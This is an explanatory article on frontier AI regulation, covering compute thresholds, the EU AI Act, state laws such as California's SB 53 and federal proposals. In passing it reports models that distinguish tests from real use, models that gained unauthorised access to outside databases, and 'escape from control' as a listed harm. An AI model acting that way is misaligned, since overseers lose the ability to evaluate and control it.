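# Regulating the largest AI models for critical harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, and what this leaves uncovered

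## What do "frontier model", "training compute" and "critical harm" mean?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that places special duties on companies developing the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains such duties, as do newer US state laws, including California's SB 53. Legislators justify these duties by pointing to rare but very severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. But the legal test usually starts with the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. Developers who use less than the stated amount are mostly exempt from the special duties. Judging whether this is a sensible filter requires knowing how a model is made and what the amount counts.

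### How developers build a model

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and a large model has billions of these weights. Training software sets them by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

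The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network a very large and varied body of text, images or sound. A language model typically learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the resulting "base model" with much less computation and much more human labour. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning).

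A model such as GPT-5 is one part of an AI system. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Added software can also let a model plan and use tools. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, does not account for these additions.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance that a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip that is now some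 years old, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. (10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so each step in the exponent is a factor of ten.)

For language models there is a simple rule of estimation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, because this work is a small part of the total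 in large models.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a second formula, based on hardware, which is useful for checking the result. It multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. Ten thousand A100s running at half their peak speed would need about 45 days to perform 6 × 10^24 operations.

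The Commission, which is the EU's executive body and enforces this part of the AI Act, recommends the "six" rule only for some dense language models, meaning those that use every parameter to process every token. It accepts any method that a developer judges accurate to within 30%. Because the law measures size by training compute, a model with fewer parameters can count as larger, as two of the Commission's worked examples show. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

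There is less agreement on which operations belong in the total. To find the riskiest models, the Commission counts nearly everything that adds to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that the developer keeps private, but not safety testing or failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that other companies often repeat it many times on the same model, which would make constant re-measurement impractical. They also concede that changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their 1% figure may also be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes newer "reasoning" models, which need additional computation in training to learn to work through a problem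 in explicit steps.

Under either method, the count stops when training ends. Running a model for its users, which engineers call inference, also takes computation, and for a popular model the total across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the AI Act's threshold as not addressing inference.

### General-purpose, specialised and frontier models

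Whether the laws cover a model depends on what kind of model it is as well as its training compute. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission considered it unfeasible to list those tasks, so it uses a rule of thumb. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

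A specialised system, by contrast, serves one domain or task, though it can be large. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech but took 10^24 FLOP to train. It meets the rule of thumb but is not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Models that only play chess or only simulate the weather are not general-purpose either, whatever their training compute. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

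The boundary is harder to draw in biology. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and Evo 2 works on genome sequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. By the Commission's rule of thumb, however, they are specialised systems, because neither holds a conversation or makes pictures. The Commission's reading carries more weight in deciding who has legal duties.

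"Frontier model" is an even looser term. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and lists several competing ones, including the view that the word is simply hype. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit defined it relatively, as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. US state laws instead set a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny. Over time, the relative and fixed definitions cover different models, because a model that crossed the threshold still counts after its rivals overtake it, and an efficiently trained new model can be among the best in the world without reaching it.

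The example model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP compares with the main legal lines as follows.

| Training compute | What the line does | Position of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Indicates a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines | 60 times the line |
| 10^25 FLOP | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk" under the AI Act | 60% of the line |
| 10^26 FLOP | Identifies a frontier model under US state laws; also the reporting line in US Executive Order 14110, now revoked | 6% of the line |

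The example model falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation. Above the threshold, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, and its developer has heavier duties. With the same 100 billion parameters, the developer would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, and training on the cluster of ten thousand A100s would take two years. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in some 20 months.

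### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies or presumes risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a measured quantity with a fixed value and subject whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The report also notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. For example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a model trained with 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP but not one trained with 9.9 × 10^24, although that small difference in compute would not itself make a model dangerous.

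The threshold selects models for scrutiny but does not measure how dangerous they are. Similarly, a customs office might open every parcel over 20 kilograms, then decide what to do based on the contents. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter". They regard compute as a crude proxy for a model's ability and an even cruder one for its risk, so they would have regulators settle most safety measures only after testing the model.

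According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced.

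A capability threshold is a level of tested ability that triggers a duty, such as the ability to guide a person without laboratory training through the production of a known pathogen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which commit each company to stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches such a level. Capability thresholds are much closer to legislators' concerns than compute thresholds are, but testers need a working model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

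### Critical harm, uplift and the spread of models

Critical harm is the very severe harm that triggers these laws. To qualify, a harm must reach a minimum severity, set in casualties or dollars of damage, and result from a listed cause, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A disaster with an unlisted cause does not count, however severe it is. California's SB 53 calls the risk of critical harm "catastrophic risk".

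One of the main worries, in the words of Executive Order 14110, is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available to them. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from a library textbook provides little uplift, even if the answer looks alarming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These safeguards were a precaution and do not show how much uplift the models provided.

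How far a dangerous ability spreads depends partly on how developers release and copy their models. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall such a model, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It takes few resources, and some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. It cannot push the best models further, since it needs a teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's compute total need not include the compute used to train the teacher, so a student can fall below a compute threshold even if much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

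## Which laws single out the largest models, and what do they require?

The compute threshold entered American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the Department of Commerce on the training run, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release, and President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, the order inspired the high thresholds in later US bills.

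The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, with a lower threshold and a wider reach. The Act starts with general-purpose models, which it defines as models that have general capabilities and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before a market release. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

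The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, reduce the large-scale risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

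### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, the bill covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model completely, including copies and lightly modified versions. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that EU negotiators never considered going that far. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he objected to singling out models by size. He then commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

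State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure. Newsom signed this one on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Washington have since copied much of its wording. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

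Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The definition depends on the computing power the developer has used or intends to use, so coverage can begin on the first day of a planned training run, long before anyone has tested the model. A small company that fine-tunes another firm's open-weight frontier model appears not to be covered, since it did not itself use 10^26 FLOP.

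Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for managing such risk if they report dangers.

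A large developer, one that together with its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must do considerably more. It must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This last duty matters because a transparency report is not due until a model is released, and a developer can run a powerful model internally for months before then.

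The company, not the state, sets the acceptable level of risk by choosing its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law then binds it to what it has written. A company that promises less therefore has weaker obligations, although publication lets outsiders compare the promises. A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or publishes nothing faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has legal duties but no matching fine. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

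The legislature stopped there because it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same findings, it conceded that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

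### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a single class of "large developers", whereas SB 53 has two tiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that this original version covered models above 10^26 operations with computing costs over $100 million.

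Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's client note, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that legislators repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

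New York's original RAISE Act covered some models that developers produce by distilling a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports that the March amendments removed this coverage along with the $100 million cost test. New York adopted California's language in their place, so a developer now has no duties under RAISE for a distilled model that stays below 10^26 FLOP.

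New York kept some features of its own. MultiState lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, an exemption for academic research and fees on large developers to pay for oversight. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years. The final text has no audit requirement and no whistleblower protection. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which gives it more room to act than California's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the reduced penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with the state's Attorney General bringing the cases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

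Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its engrossed version repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 and $500 million tests. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

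The auditor reports on whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and on how good its internal controls are. An auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. Still, this is more than California or New York requires, since under their laws a developer need only disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

According to the National Law Review, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later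 one.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three statutes together as a de facto national compliance standard because companies deploy these models nationwide. All three states use the same compute threshold, so a model too small to be covered by California's law isn't covered by the other two either.

### The federal proposals

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace these state laws. CSIS recounts the attempts so far. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December the President signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state law.

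Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 complicated this policy. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before companies release the most capable systems. The order it issued in June made government access before release voluntary.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and divides developers into three tiers:

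- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer has also earned more than $50 million, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over the past 36 months. It adds a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration with the Department of Commerce.
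- A very large developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to examine its safety practices continuously.

These verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which goes beyond the compliance check in Illinois. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives verifiers a standard, but applying it requires comparing everyday benefits with a rare disaster whose probability nobody knows well.

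The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. Breaching the ordinary reporting duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and this penalty, unlike California's, would apply to frontier developers of every size.

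The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside verification or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive incident reports and bring enforcement cases, and states could still regulate how people use AI.

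Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends its narrow scope, arguing that it targets the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups free to spend their time on new technology (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The Center for Data Innovation says that a broad definition of covered models burdens fairly harmless ones, while a narrow definition misses risky ones.

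Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the size tests at least every two years but could only raise them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and the limits on state law might prevent California from doing so. Covering the model would then probably take another act of Congress. The Carnegie Endowment records a similar objection from critics of California's SB 1047, who argued that a threshold regulators cannot adapt may eventually capture routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. CSIS is wary of preemption because it regards the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law.

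Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rival draft that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has given members of Congress. The draft follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework's rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and release reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review them regularly.

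Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to intervene than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can then contest. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Department of Commerce could try to halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has an interest in these terms because its own models would be subject to them.

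Neither proposal had become law by early November, when Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees.

### Three developers under the same rules

The table sets out scope and duties side by side. "Large" has the meaning that each law or bill gives it.

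| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Report training, security and test results | Department of Commerce | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; presumption of systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
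| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan and shutdown ability; duties on computing suppliers | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; large if revenue exceeds $500 million | All: release reports, incident reports in 15 days. Large: safety framework and risk summaries | Attorney General; up to $1 million, large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
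| New York RAISE Act | Same tests as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours; large developers pay fees and file disclosures | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same tests as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours; large developers file disclosures and undergo yearly audits | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
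| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Release and incident reports; then framework and audit; then continuous verification | Department of Commerce, federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breach of an emergency order | Bill, referred to House committees in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | Testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation | Department of Commerce, which must ask a court to halt a model | Private draft |

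A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, must already publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments under California law. From January 2027 it must also file disclosures in New York and Illinois, and it could have to report a single critical safety incident to three states on different deadlines. Illinois will also require the audit from 2028. If the company offers the model in Europe, it also has the EU's systemic-risk duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as large once it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, but it would not face continuous verification until that spending reached $10 billion.

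In California, a startup with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and $20 million a year in revenue must publish the basic facts of a release and report incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk. These requirements are much lighter than the larger company's, even though the startup's model could be just as capable. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so the startup also counts as large if a large technology company controls it. A minority investment without control does not have this effect.

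This startup's duties depend heavily on which size test applies. Under New York's original Act, spending more than $100 million on computing would have brought the startup the full set of duties, however little it earned. The final Act uses revenue instead. Earning $20 million a year for three years would pass the federal FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, so the startup would count as large under that Act if it also spent $1 billion on AI over the same period. Anthropic's framework would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion on research in a single year. The EU applies its systemic-risk duties in full, regardless of revenue or spending.

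The laws differ most for a laboratory whose best model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It has no duties as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, and would have none under the FRONTIER Act, even if it earns billions of dollars and its model performs as well as those of its larger rivals. In the EU, the same model is at six times the compute threshold, so the laboratory must test it and reduce its risks unless the laboratory rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

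If this laboratory later trains a second model above 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer, but its published framework need only cover the second model. As a small exception, SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic danger from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold.

### What reviewers make of the first year

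Two reviews assessed the state laws in late 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The findings in SB 53 lend this some support. The major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also makes it harder for developers to abandon a promise when competition increases.

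In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also treat SB 53 as a beginning. They say the law is meant to produce evidence by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices, which public bodies then check. In the year after it passed, they write, some previously hypothetical risks were documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to AI developers or to the California office that receives the incident reports, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the subject.

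There is still little public evidence on whether SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027, and the penalties depend on violations that outsiders may find hard to detect. Bailey's case for transparency therefore rests more on how the law is supposed to work than on its results.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat who should be covered as an open choice for California, one of several early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would then have to act on the advice. In its review, the department must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that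 a developer can apply before training. Capability thresholds would be hard to apply before training, so these criteria favor measures such as training compute and revenue.

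## What harms do the laws name, and do they cover AI built into weapons?

A law's definition of harm determines which dangers a covered developer must assess and report. The US definitions require a minimum severity, a listed cause, and a causal link to the developer's model, and most add exceptions. A disaster must meet all of these requirements, but some summaries make this easy to miss. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the causes as separate items. Under the statute, help with a chemical weapon counts only if it could contribute to the stated number of casualties or amount of damage.

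### How severe the harm must be

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. Its definitions did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, only casualties counted, so a radiological device that closed a port without hurting many people would have qualified only under a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity.

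As signed, New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) set the threshold for "critical harm" at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, though an earlier draft required more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March amendments replaced New York's term with California's, which roughly halved the casualty figure. The Illinois General Assembly used the same figures.

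Under SB 53, the harm must also arise from a single incident. If a criminal group used a model to carry out 40 ransomware attacks costing $30 million each, the damage would total $1.2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. SB 1047 would have added up the damage from a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, excludes falls in the value of shares from the financial losses it counts. An attack that destroyed $300 million of a bank's property and took $5 billion off its market value would therefore count as $300 million. The federal FRONTIER Act has the same rule, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists it for California too.

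| Text | Minimum severity | Listed causes | Covers a cyberattack that a person directs with AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions and the target is critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act as signed (since replaced) | 100 people or $1 billion | CBRN weapons; serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention | Doubtful |
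| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and some crimes without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Yes, if the help concerns a "cyber weapon" |
| Anthropic's draft bill (power to halt a model) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from control | Apparently |
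| EU Code of Practice | No number | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Yes |

### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 53's wording on human involvement leaves a large gap. In AGORA's copy, the statute covers a cyberattack only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to the crimes it lists: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

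A criminal could ask a frontier model to find a flaw in software that hospitals use and write code that exploits it, then choose the targets, launch the attack and cause $2 billion in damage. The weapons clause would not apply because it covers only CBRN weapons, and the cyberattack clause would not apply because a person supervised the attack. The remaining clause covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but this model did what its user asked. The attack would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the criminal could not have carried it out without the model.

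If the criminal instead gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it for a week to pick targets and break into them, the clause probably applies. Many real attacks would fall between these cases, with a person approving some steps and ignoring others. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so a developer has some freedom to decide which of these attacks its risk assessment covers.

SB 1047 would have covered the hospital attack because it applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. The original RAISE Act was less clear. It had no separate cyber clause, but its list of crimes included aiding and abetting. A lawyer could have argued that a model answering a hacker's questions aids the crime, although those questions look very much like human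 intervention.

The FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap by adding a "cyber weapon" to the CBRN list. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers assistance with such a weapon that is not publicly available, even if the model does not act alone. But the text does not define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether a short program that exploits one flaw would count.

The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill (Anthropic, 2026) names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It does not limit the cyber category to autonomous attacks, but it recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which has that limit. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill's power to halt a model covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control. Neither list includes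 chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How closely the model must contribute

SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause, and the statute sets no minimum probability for the harm.

The original RAISE Act covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", then added three conditions for harm inflicted by a person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. And better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. (The Future of Privacy Forum reverse this last condition, describing it as a requirement that nobody could have prevented the harm.)

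These conditions matter most for weapons, because someone other than the developer nearly always carries out the attack. If 100 million people use a chatbot and one of them builds a chemical weapon, the developer could have foreseen that somebody might try, but it is much harder to argue that an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the chatbot.

New York had reason to require a stricter link because, as Gluck points out, the original RAISE Act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 contained a similar ban. SB 53 has none, so its definition mostly determines what a developer has to assess and disclose. Legislators could accept a looser link in SB 53 because a mistake about what the definition covers has milder consequences for the developer.

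### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This puts into law the idea of uplift, meaning the help a model adds beyond what other sources already provide. The exception covers only information, though. A model can also help by finding the mistake in a particular experiment, and a developer could not easily argue that a textbook provides the same help.

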